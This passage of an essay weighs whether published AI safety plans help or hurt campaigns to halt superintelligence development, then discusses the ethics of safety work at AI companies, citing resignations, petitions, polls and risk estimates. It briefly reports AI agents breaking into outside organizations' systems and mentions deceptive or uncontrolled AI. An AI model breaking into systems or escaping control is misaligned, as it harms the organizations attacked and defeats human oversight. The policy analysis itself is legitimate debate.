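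They answer that nobody can be sure AI will destroy humanity no matter what people do, and that a small disaster might prevent a larger one by making people more careful. They are also unpersuaded by a version of Holism that relies on learning from worse failures, because they think the case against chalk applies again to every new climb.

Defenders of minimal plans mostly deny that failure is nearly certain. Hobbhahn hoped to keep the first automated researchers under control long enough for them to find better methods, which makes sense only if failure is avoidable. But even if it is avoidable, safeguards could increase expected deaths. Suppose that without safeguards an early failure would certainly kill 10,000 people and frighten everyone into stopping, while with safeguards the only possible failure would kill all 8 billion. The safeguards would reduce expected deaths only if they kept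 the chance of that failure below 1 in 800,000.

That result depends on people stopping after the small disaster. If they carry on, the 10,000 deaths come in addition to the later danger, and leaving out the safeguards has achieved nothing. Defenders can also deny the comparison premise when a company is already racing as fast as it can. Safeguards then don't make the company go further, just as chalk doesn't take a climber higher if he would make the same climb without it. One person in an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues made roughly this point, observing that developers were rushing ahead even though they knew of no promising alignment methods.

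Pessimists like Yudkowsky can't make much use of the argument either, because it recommends accepting a low fall to avoid a high one, and they expect the first serious fall to be fatal. Another participant in the discussion noted that the main safety measure Yudkowsky proposes is a halt, which looks nothing like the climber's chalk. Yudkowsky wants the climber to come down while she is still four feet up. Cappelen and colleagues' example doesn't include that option, but they mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument.

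## The 2025 superintelligence statement: do minimal plans help or hurt the campaign for a halt?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this ban with the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023.

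More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. A reply to plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post announcing the statement, quoted a poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and 5 percent supported the fast, unregulated development then under way.

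Researchers who plan for a continuing race had to decide whether to sign the 2025 superintelligence statement. Their reasons for signing or not signing are some evidence about whether minimal plans make a halt less likely.

### Two camps or two plans?

In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a statement acknowledging that AI might cause human extinction. Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, offered the 2025 statement to the chief executive of every American frontier developer, and none of them signed. He thought the 2025 statement neatly separated two groups that the earlier one had grouped together.

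People in Tegmark's Camp A believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China, for example, so their own company or country should build it first, and safely. Camp B opposes the race because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, or might take power away from people or kill them. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a company may not sell until independent experts have approved them. Companies could still build powerful AI tools under such standards if they could keep them under control.

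Many replies objected to the division into two camps. One commenter was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand a third position: try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and don't expect a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. Another thought Camp B would probably fail and was trying to make Camp A's approach less deadly, but supported Camp B as far as it had any chance. Shlegeris would also be hard to place, since he called the risk from his own plan totally unacceptable but continued planning. A defender of Tegmark's post replied that he disliked polarization but also the prospect of his loved ones dying, and that people who want to prevent superintelligence need to know who doesn't.

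*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, whose author expects alignment to fail, also expresses concern about sorting people into sides. Sincere safety researchers who are asked which side they are on may move closer to colleagues who race for status, and supporting a halt may become a mark of belonging to the other side. The author prefers to ask whether stopping the race internationally would be better than what happens by default. Someone who thinks a halt very unlikely can still publicly answer yes.

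The post also contains an argument about funding that doesn't depend on pessimism. Suppose a donor thinks safety work in a race is ten times as promising as campaigning for a halt, but safety work already has a hundred times the funding. If doubling a cause's funding halves the good done by the next dollar, the donor should give to the campaign, where that dollar does ten times as much good. The hundredfold figure is invented. The author wasn't sure whether large donors opposed a halt or were just uncomfortable backing something so far outside mainstream politics.

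One commenter disputed the claim that the two plans don't conflict, arguing that someone who expects alignment to go well and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to want the race to go faster. This describes some people at AI companies, but not an author who recommends that companies slow down wherever they can.

### What plans could cost the campaign

Minimal plans could take talent and money that would otherwise go to the campaign. A person who shared Tegmark's post on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the vast majority of money, power and influence in that movement was on Camp A's side. This, too, is a halt advocate's impression without figures. It is also unclear how much the campaign could gain. An engineer who is good at catching deceptive models may be a poor lobbyist, and a donor who gave up on safety research might fund malaria nets instead. But some people do switch.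 *Plan 1 and Plan 2* was written by someone who had spent about three and a half years mostly on alignment research and was moving to work on a halt, believing that too little time was left for the research to succeed.

Plans could also reassure politicians. A minister who doesn't want to confront the AI companies could point to a published plan and say that experts are dealing with the problem. This is plausible, especially if officials read a summary that leaves out the remaining risk. However, the politicians who have refused a slowdown mostly talk about China rather than safety plans.

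The third possible cost is that experts become reluctant to sign statements like the one from 2025. Here the replies to Tegmark are useful, because several people explained why they would not sign:

- An OpenAI employee thought the statement too vague to turn into law, since nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how developing it differs from developing AI in general. The employee also feared that a prohibition would push companies and countries into working secretly.
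- Someone who had signed the 2023 statement liked the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, having lived in California for decades and lost faith in deciding things by popular vote.
- An employee of a leading company had told Tegmark privately that he would sign if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career.

None of these reasons is that a safety plan makes a halt unnecessary. The OpenAI employee also encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it, and did not expect them to suffer for it. Tegmark offered nervous employees a way to sign only if a certain number of colleagues did too. He answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that legislators work out definitions after there is political will for a ban, as they did with child pornography.

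People are not always aware of why they hold back from signing a statement. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed biases that might draw people toward safety work in a race, including a desire for wealth, a wish not to look weird to friends, and a need to feel in control of events. Someone with these biases might sincerely object to the wording of any statement. But the commenter was describing the attractions of a career in AI, which would exist even if nobody had ever published a minimal plan.

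### What plans could add

Plans can also help the campaign. When an author who isn't asking for a ban estimates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe under a good plan, halt advocates can cite that estimate more convincingly than one of their own. A halt would also need some of the work that plans recommend, such as checking what other developers are doing with their chips.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask for a slowdown or a halt, but a government with such tools would find a halt much easier to enforce. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of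 OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive.

The headline refers to a standard puzzle in game theory, in which each company is better off racing whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone slowed down. An employee can therefore sincerely want a slowdown while helping a company to race. The petition also suggests that the wording of the 2025 statement mattered, because many people inside the companies were willing to sign something that asked for less.

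Plan authors have started to design the brakes as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes four options from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. They must devote minimum shares of computing power to customers and to published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
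3. They may do AI research only with older models, for example ones that are nine months behind.
4. Outside assessors enforce a limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

A critic could use the last example as evidence for the normalization claim, because anyone who hears "1 percent" without working out the yearly risk will think it much safer than it is. A monthly risk of 1 percent compounds to 11.4 percent over a year, more than a thousand times the limit that British regulators set for a member of the public. If three companies were each at the 1 percent limit and their risks were independent, the yearly risk would be about 30 percent. However, the AI Futures Project offered the number only as an example, and even this limit might restrict companies more than having none.

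### How much of a halt is a plan worth?

The costs and benefits can go into one calculation. Let h be the chance of a halt if nobody publishes the plan, and d the amount by which publishing it lowers that chance. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe in a race without the plan, r₁ the risk in a race with it, and rH the risk under a halt. The overall risk is then:

without the plan: (1 − h) × r₀ + h × rH

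with the plan: (1 − h + d) × r₁ + (h − d) × rH

As long as a halt is safer than a race with the plan, the plan lowers the overall risk when:

d < (1 − h) × (r₀ − r₁) ÷ (r₁ − rH)

The right-hand side is the most the plan can reduce the chance of a halt without doing net harm. The numerator is the plan's benefit in worlds where no halt was coming anyway. The denominator is what people lose when a race with the plan replaces a halt that would otherwise have happened.

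All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Example | h | r₀ | r₁ | rH | Limit on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk, helpful plan | 10% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 54 points |
| Pessimist's view | 10% | 95% | 93% | 10% | about 2 points |
| Moderate risk, likelier halt | 40% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 36 points |
| Moderate risk, plan rarely used | 10% | 50% | 47% | 10% | about 7 points |

In the first row the limit is 54 percentage points, but the chance of a halt is only 10 percent, so no plan could lower it by that much. Even if publishing the plan ruled out a halt, the overall risk would fall from 46 to 35 percent. For the pessimist in the second row, as in the earlier example, lowering the chance of a halt by about 2 points would cancel the plan's benefit.

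In the third row, where the chance of a halt is 40 percent, the same helpful plan can do harm, because it could in principle lower that chance by more than the 36 points the plan is worth. Defenders of minimal plans who dismissed the lost-halt claim when nobody in government was talking about a halt should therefore reconsider it if governments begin to discuss one.

The last row assumes that companies follow the plan in only one race out of five. The plan's average benefit then falls from 15 points to 3, but any harm to the campaign stays the same, because politicians can feel reassured by a plan that no company uses. This may be the most realistic difficulty for authors outside the companies, who can't make anyone carry out the plans they publish.

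Nobody has measured d, and the calculation doesn't determine it. One forum post probably does little to change the chance of a halt or to lower the risk in a race, so h, d and the risks are easier to think of as describing the whole effort to plan for a race. d may also be negative, because a plan that frightens readers or produces a working method of inspecting data centers could raise the chance of a halt. Both critics and defenders would then have reason to welcome the plan.

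### The halt that MIRI wants

The values of h and rH depend on what kind of halt people have in mind. MIRI's proposal is the most detailed. Its researchers' November 2025 draft agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

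The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. The drafters thought this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it straight away, but acknowledged that better training methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will did not yet exist.

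The most obvious doubt about a halt is that the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, lack the political will for it. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as quoted by Axios. China has called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favor a slower pace, but questioned whether an international agreement was feasible.

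Some people doubt that a free society could enforce a halt. On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). A limit of sixteen chips is low enough to cover many university departments and small companies. Inspecting large data centers is much less intrusive, because their electricity use and equipment make them hard to hide. Hodak's objection would therefore become stronger if researchers learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips, which MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent. It is unclear whether officials could enforce that ban without watching researchers closely.

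A third doubt is how long a pause would hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In its main version, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if they race, 6.7 percent if both keep to a two-year pause, and 2.3 percent if they keep to a three-year one. But computing power grows during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up at the start and less than six after two years. The two sides would have to review the agreement within about 19 months, or 25 with matched safety research. In a slower version of the model, where AI's period of fastest progress lasts 36 months instead of 18, a two-year pause leaves a 26 percent risk.

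These percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show the trade-off when a halt works well only for a while. Suppose the risk is 80 percent in a race and 6.7 percent under a two-year pause, and the chance of a halt is again 10 percent. A plan that lowered the risk in a race to 70 percent would then be worth adopting even if it reduced the chance of a halt by up to 14 points. That is more than the whole chance of a halt, even though the pause is very effective.

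Another result from the same model supports a bolder sort of safety plan. If the leader immediately pauses alone and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. The pause can last about a year before the follower overtakes the leader. A leader that uses up its lead this way gets much of the benefit of a mutual pause without needing anyone else's agreement, so a plan that recommends this could reduce the risk far more than one that only adds monitoring. But most companies have shown little wish to give up a lead.

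It is also unclear how a halt would end. The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus first, but researchers disagree about which dangers are real and which methods would deal with them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts and predicts that most of the answers will conflict at first. If a halt continued until all these people agreed, it might last for decades. Many signatories find that acceptable because they would rather wait than guess. Others in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* thought that a long pause would become politically unstable, or would create a bureaucracy that stifled useful as well as dangerous innovation.

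The same discussion contains an argument for racing first and pausing later. On this view, governments won't accept a serious pause until they have seen a frightening demonstration, so a careful company should build a system that provides one, show it to world leaders, and then use up its lead working on safety. This reverses the lost-halt claim by making racing the way to get a halt. The argument relies on the company stopping when it has most to gain by continuing, and on the system staying under control.

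### What changed in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, discussion of a halt had spread beyond a few campaigners, and AI researchers' views seem to have shifted substantially. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 and found that about 35 percent preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster. A survey of AI researchers reported on 7 November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differed, and the researchers who answered may have differed too, so the change could be smaller than it looks. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a brief delay with people who want the 2025 statement made law.

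The public is at least as worried. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In one of them, described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026), 64 percent said "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it, which is closer to Plan A than to the 2025 statement.

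Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The OpenAI employee's worry about definitions also appears in the article's headline. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

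That month Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

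### Do open estimates feed opposition or acceptance?

The lawsuit is the clearest example of a frank warning leading to opposition. When an executive says that AI might end civilization, halt advocates can quote the statement in court, and the company can't easily dismiss it as an outsider's opinion. If such warnings mainly made people accept the risk, they would be of little use to halt advocates.

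The polls are harder to interpret. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, so the fear was common almost a year before Evan Hubinger's estimate caused a panic online. In a September 2026 poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, but the two results may not be comparable. Other events in 2026 could also have worried people. AI agents from several companies broke into other organizations' systems, and many people feared for their jobs. One truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks on the highway day and night.

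The SmarterArticles post argues that the public has accepted the risk. In the YouGov poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone can read that AI may kill everyone and ask a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. But people can use a product without consenting to the race that produced it. One person giving up chatbots would not slow AI development, just as one person giving up flying would not slow climate change. Votes and signatures are a better test of what people will accept, and by that measure opposition has grown.

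The Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown even after the companies' own leaders had joined them. Trump told reporters in September 2026, in remarks quoted by Hendrix, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, had compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned, according to Axios, that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If he is right, rivalry does more than any safety plan to make the risk tolerable to the people with the power to reduce it. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise expects competing incentives to make a slowdown unlikely.

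So far, openly stated risk estimates seem to have increased public opposition more than acceptance, though a halt still does not look close. But most of the estimates that got attention came from company leaders and employees, not from minimal plans. A plan's effect probably depends on whether readers notice its estimate of the remaining risk. Campaigners can use an estimate that appears on the first page, but if it first comes out in an interview three weeks later, a politician may remember only that there is a plan.

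The lawsuit could also make executives less frank about the risk of catastrophe. A company whose executives' warnings appear in a complaint has good reason to tell them to stop giving numbers. Halt advocates would then depend more on independent writers for frank estimates, including those whose plans some advocates would prefer to keep unpublished.

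## Jacob Coxon's resignation: is it wrong to do safety work inside a racing company?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Five days later the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, over similar concerns, had reached about 6 million.

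The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and that he was leaving the industry altogether. He did not call the work fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other employees to rethink their work. Some of those employees do safety research because they share his fears. If their companies are gambling with everyone's lives, the complicity claim may apply to them too.

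### People who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He believed the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, he considered the risk from current models low and was mainly worried about AI that improves itself.

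His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had just published an essay calling for a slower pace without a halt to training.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, which implies nearly 6 percent a year in the second and third years. He thought most people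 could die if it happened. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a much higher figure. In a TIME essay on 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. This rough figure reflected his view that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course, so he wanted an immediate pause.

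All of them take the danger seriously, but they have made very different choices about where to work.

### What makes a person complicit

According to Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, how much blame a person deserves for helping in someone else's wrong depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the person is for the act that contributed to it
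- how much that act contributed
- how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose

Lepora and Goodin think a person who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even if she doesn't share its purpose, though sharing it makes her complicity worse. So an AI researcher's hope that nobody dies is no defense. Hubinger and Marks could hardly claim ignorance either, since they publicly warned of the danger themselves.

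Purpose is harder to judge. Critics accuse Anthropic of imposing an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it, though nobody there wants human extinction. An employee who wants Anthropic to reach superintelligence first shares the purpose of racing, however much she dreads the possible result, while one who would rather see a halt shares much less of it.

One can judge the size of a contribution by how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could undo it. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of an assassination, in which firing the rifle counts for more than obtaining it. It also matters whether a person made the plan or merely went along with it. By these criteria, a chief executive who decides to start a training run bears more responsibility than an engineer who maintains the computers it runs on.

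Lawson (2013) goes further in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, arguing that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm deserve blame even if their own part makes no difference to it. On this view, it is no excuse that somebody else would have done the job. But the principle alone could also apply to the company's accountants, and perhaps its customers. Distinguishing them from the people who train the models requires something like Lepora and Goodin's scale.

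People can also contribute through their reputations. A respected safety researcher may reassure recruits, investors and officials just by accepting a job. If she then does excellent research, she reassures them even more.

Someone can be complicit in a wrong and still be doing the right thing. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers who compromise with militias, drawing on experience of providing emergency medicine in war zones. They hold that contributing to wrongdoing is always wrong in itself, but may be justified if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A safety researcher could therefore admit complicity and still have a good reason to stay.

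### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

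If only consequences count, George should obviously accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams thought many people would doubt that this answer could be right. He argued that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for everything he could have prevented others from doing. If George has to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody worse is waiting to replace him, other people's plans determine how he lives.

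Coxon's old job resembled George's more than Hubinger's does. George would help the world only by doing weapons research less eagerly than the man who would otherwise take the job. Likewise, a worried pretraining researcher who stays because a keener one would replace him reduces the danger only if he is worse at the job, which he would probably have to hide from his employer. A safety researcher, whose work is supposed to reduce the danger directly, is more like a chemist who joins George's laboratory to prevent leaks and develop antidotes. Her work could still help the laboratory produce weapons, since it might hesitate to make one it could not store safely.

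The replacement argument also reduces the credit a safety researcher can claim. If another good candidate would take the post, she contributes only the difference between her work and theirs. A company that attracts many worried, talented people therefore gains less from hiring another than a careless competitor would.

Anthropic has defended its own work with the same argument the employee uses for staying, that someone worse would take its place. In June 2026 it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, but warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

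If several hundred of a company's best researchers left together, they would be hard to replace and their departure might slow the company considerably, even though any one of them would be easy to replace and would achieve little by leaving alone. But the most worried employees are more likely to leave, and if only they go, those who remain will be the least likely to object when something looks dangerous. Employees could avoid this by pledging to quit only if a certain number of colleagues did too, as Max Tegmark proposed for signatures on the superintelligence statement.

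### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice from Coxon in the autumn of 2025. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. He left to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

Many halt advocates would agree with most of what Carlsmith says about the danger in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important role in it. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. In his view, the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, so the only viable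 argument for building superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway.

He joined because he thought companies could do some useful things better than outsiders can. They can run alignment experiments on the strongest models and publish the results, and they can show the public alarming behavior in their own systems. Their support for regulation may also carry unusual weight. He thought Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do these things. He felt worse about the future when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, though he noted that one must also imagine what its employees would do instead. He also wanted to see how the problems he had written about for years looked in practice.

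Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on Anthropic doing more good than harm. As a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but some employees can push in a better direction. He cited Hubinger as someone for whom working at Anthropic seemed right. He also acknowledged the argument that his new job is less important because most of the danger from misalignment may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, however well written.

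One reply called Carlsmith's post a full justification for not working at Anthropic that somehow reached the opposite conclusion. The critic thought he could have had great influence as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public advocate for an international treaty. Another reader answered that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. But the critic had a point that doing more good than whoever would otherwise have taken the job isn't enough, because Carlsmith might have done more good elsewhere. Carlsmith acknowledged that most of his uncertainty was about his alternatives, but kept the details private.

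A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested a practical use for Carlsmith's position at the company. The commenter noted that many Anthropic employees seemed to agree with Carlsmith's darkest statements, but the company's lobbying did not seem to reflect them. Employees could ask the policy team whether it agreed with those statements and, if so, whether it planned to tell lawmakers.

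### Evidence that insiders changed a decision

An employee who claims influence is claiming to have caused the company to act differently. The best evidence would be a case where the company gave up something it wanted after its safety staff objected and before outsiders were pressing for it. Spending more on safety research or letting researchers publish may be useful, but neither shows that the company would give anything up.

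Carlsmith believes Anthropic took costly steps in the past to avoid advancing the most powerful AI. If so, safety concerns once changed what the company did. But he also says that its reluctance eventually gave way, and he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected racing to make it cut corners later. He had been there only four months and worked on pretraining, so his observation is weak evidence either way.

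The events of that summer are also hard to interpret. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, after disclosing that their models had broken into outside computer systems. Safety staff may well have demanded this, but embarrassing publicity alone could have led the companies to do the same.

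Christiano's position offers a clearer test of whether someone inside a company can make a difference. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, his committee can halt the release of a model even if it is within the company's own risk limits. If the committee did this against management's wishes, that would be strong evidence that insiders can make a difference. Some commenters doubted that this power would be enough, because an AI can become dangerous during training or internal use, before anyone considers releasing it. They also feared that OpenAI might ignore the committee. Christiano asked people to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

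Employees could also say in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if Anthropic kept him from writing as freely as he wanted. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would. But he did not say how he would recognize that time.

Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, has said he would not want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. A pause might persuade governments to act, or competitors might dismiss it and carry on. This position is sensible, but it leaves an employee a lot of room to decide that it is not yet time to stop.

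People who leave should face the same test. Coxon's resignation reached a very large audience, and Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days later, though the timing doesn't show that the resignation caused the essay. Anthropic kept building, and in paddo's view Amodei's public agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

### Pay, friends and loyalty

A commenter on Carlsmith's post reported that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Much of pay like this is company equity, which loses value if the company slows down. Another commenter thought someone who helps decide how an AI should behave ought to refuse equity, because they might one day have to conclude that further training was unsafe.

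Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he also gave weight to being able to donate, help his family and have more freedom in his career. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion was sure that equity contributed only a tiny part of his own bias. He worried more about the influence of his friends, his stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders don't. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. If he was right, most of his bias would remain even if he gave up his equity.

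Donating equity does not fully remove the conflict either. One employee had legally pledged half of his equity to charity, and said that Anthropic would match some early employees' donations three to one. A pledge like this reduces the temptation of personal wealth, but someone who hopes to save thousands of lives with the money still has a reason to want the company's value to rise, and may feel better about wanting it.

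Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies. Christiano has no OpenAI equity, but readers asked him about the standard agreement he had signed when he left the company in 2021, which restricted criticism of it. He had never discussed the agreement publicly. One reader thought this was a bad sign in someone who might have to blow the whistle, but found his explanation reasonable.

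Loyalty doesn't always make people play down the danger. In Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, argues that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a religious energy that distorts their forecasts. He thinks they overestimate how quickly AI can improve itself. If he is right, an employee may be too worried about AI in general and too forgiving of her own part in it, because believing that everything depends on the next few years makes the risk seem larger and her job more important.

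### Admitting the risk in public

Coxon had written that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). Hubinger did the opposite, which made some people furious. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the companies were developing what they themselves described as weapons, and that "now they're bragging about it".

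Lepora and Goodin's theory partly supports Newport's anger. In their theory, knowing about a wrong is part of what makes a contributor complicit. Hubinger's post therefore removed the excuse of ignorance he might otherwise have had, and it did not reduce whatever his work contributes to the race.

But the post did make it harder for Anthropic to benefit from his reputation. Anyone who had assumed that the company must have a plan because a serious person led its alignment research learned from him that it didn't. The post also gave outsiders a reason to act. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he still welcomed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's products and suggested that Congress step in. If part of the wrong is exposing people to a danger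 without their consent, telling them about it at least gives them a chance to refuse.

paddo argues that Coxon's warning spread so far because people still inside the companies confirmed it. Readers could have dismissed Coxon as a recent hire with a grievance if Hubinger hadn't posted, and Hubinger might have had no occasion to write without Coxon's resignation. This is a good argument for having worried people both inside and outside the companies, provided the ones inside are free to speak.

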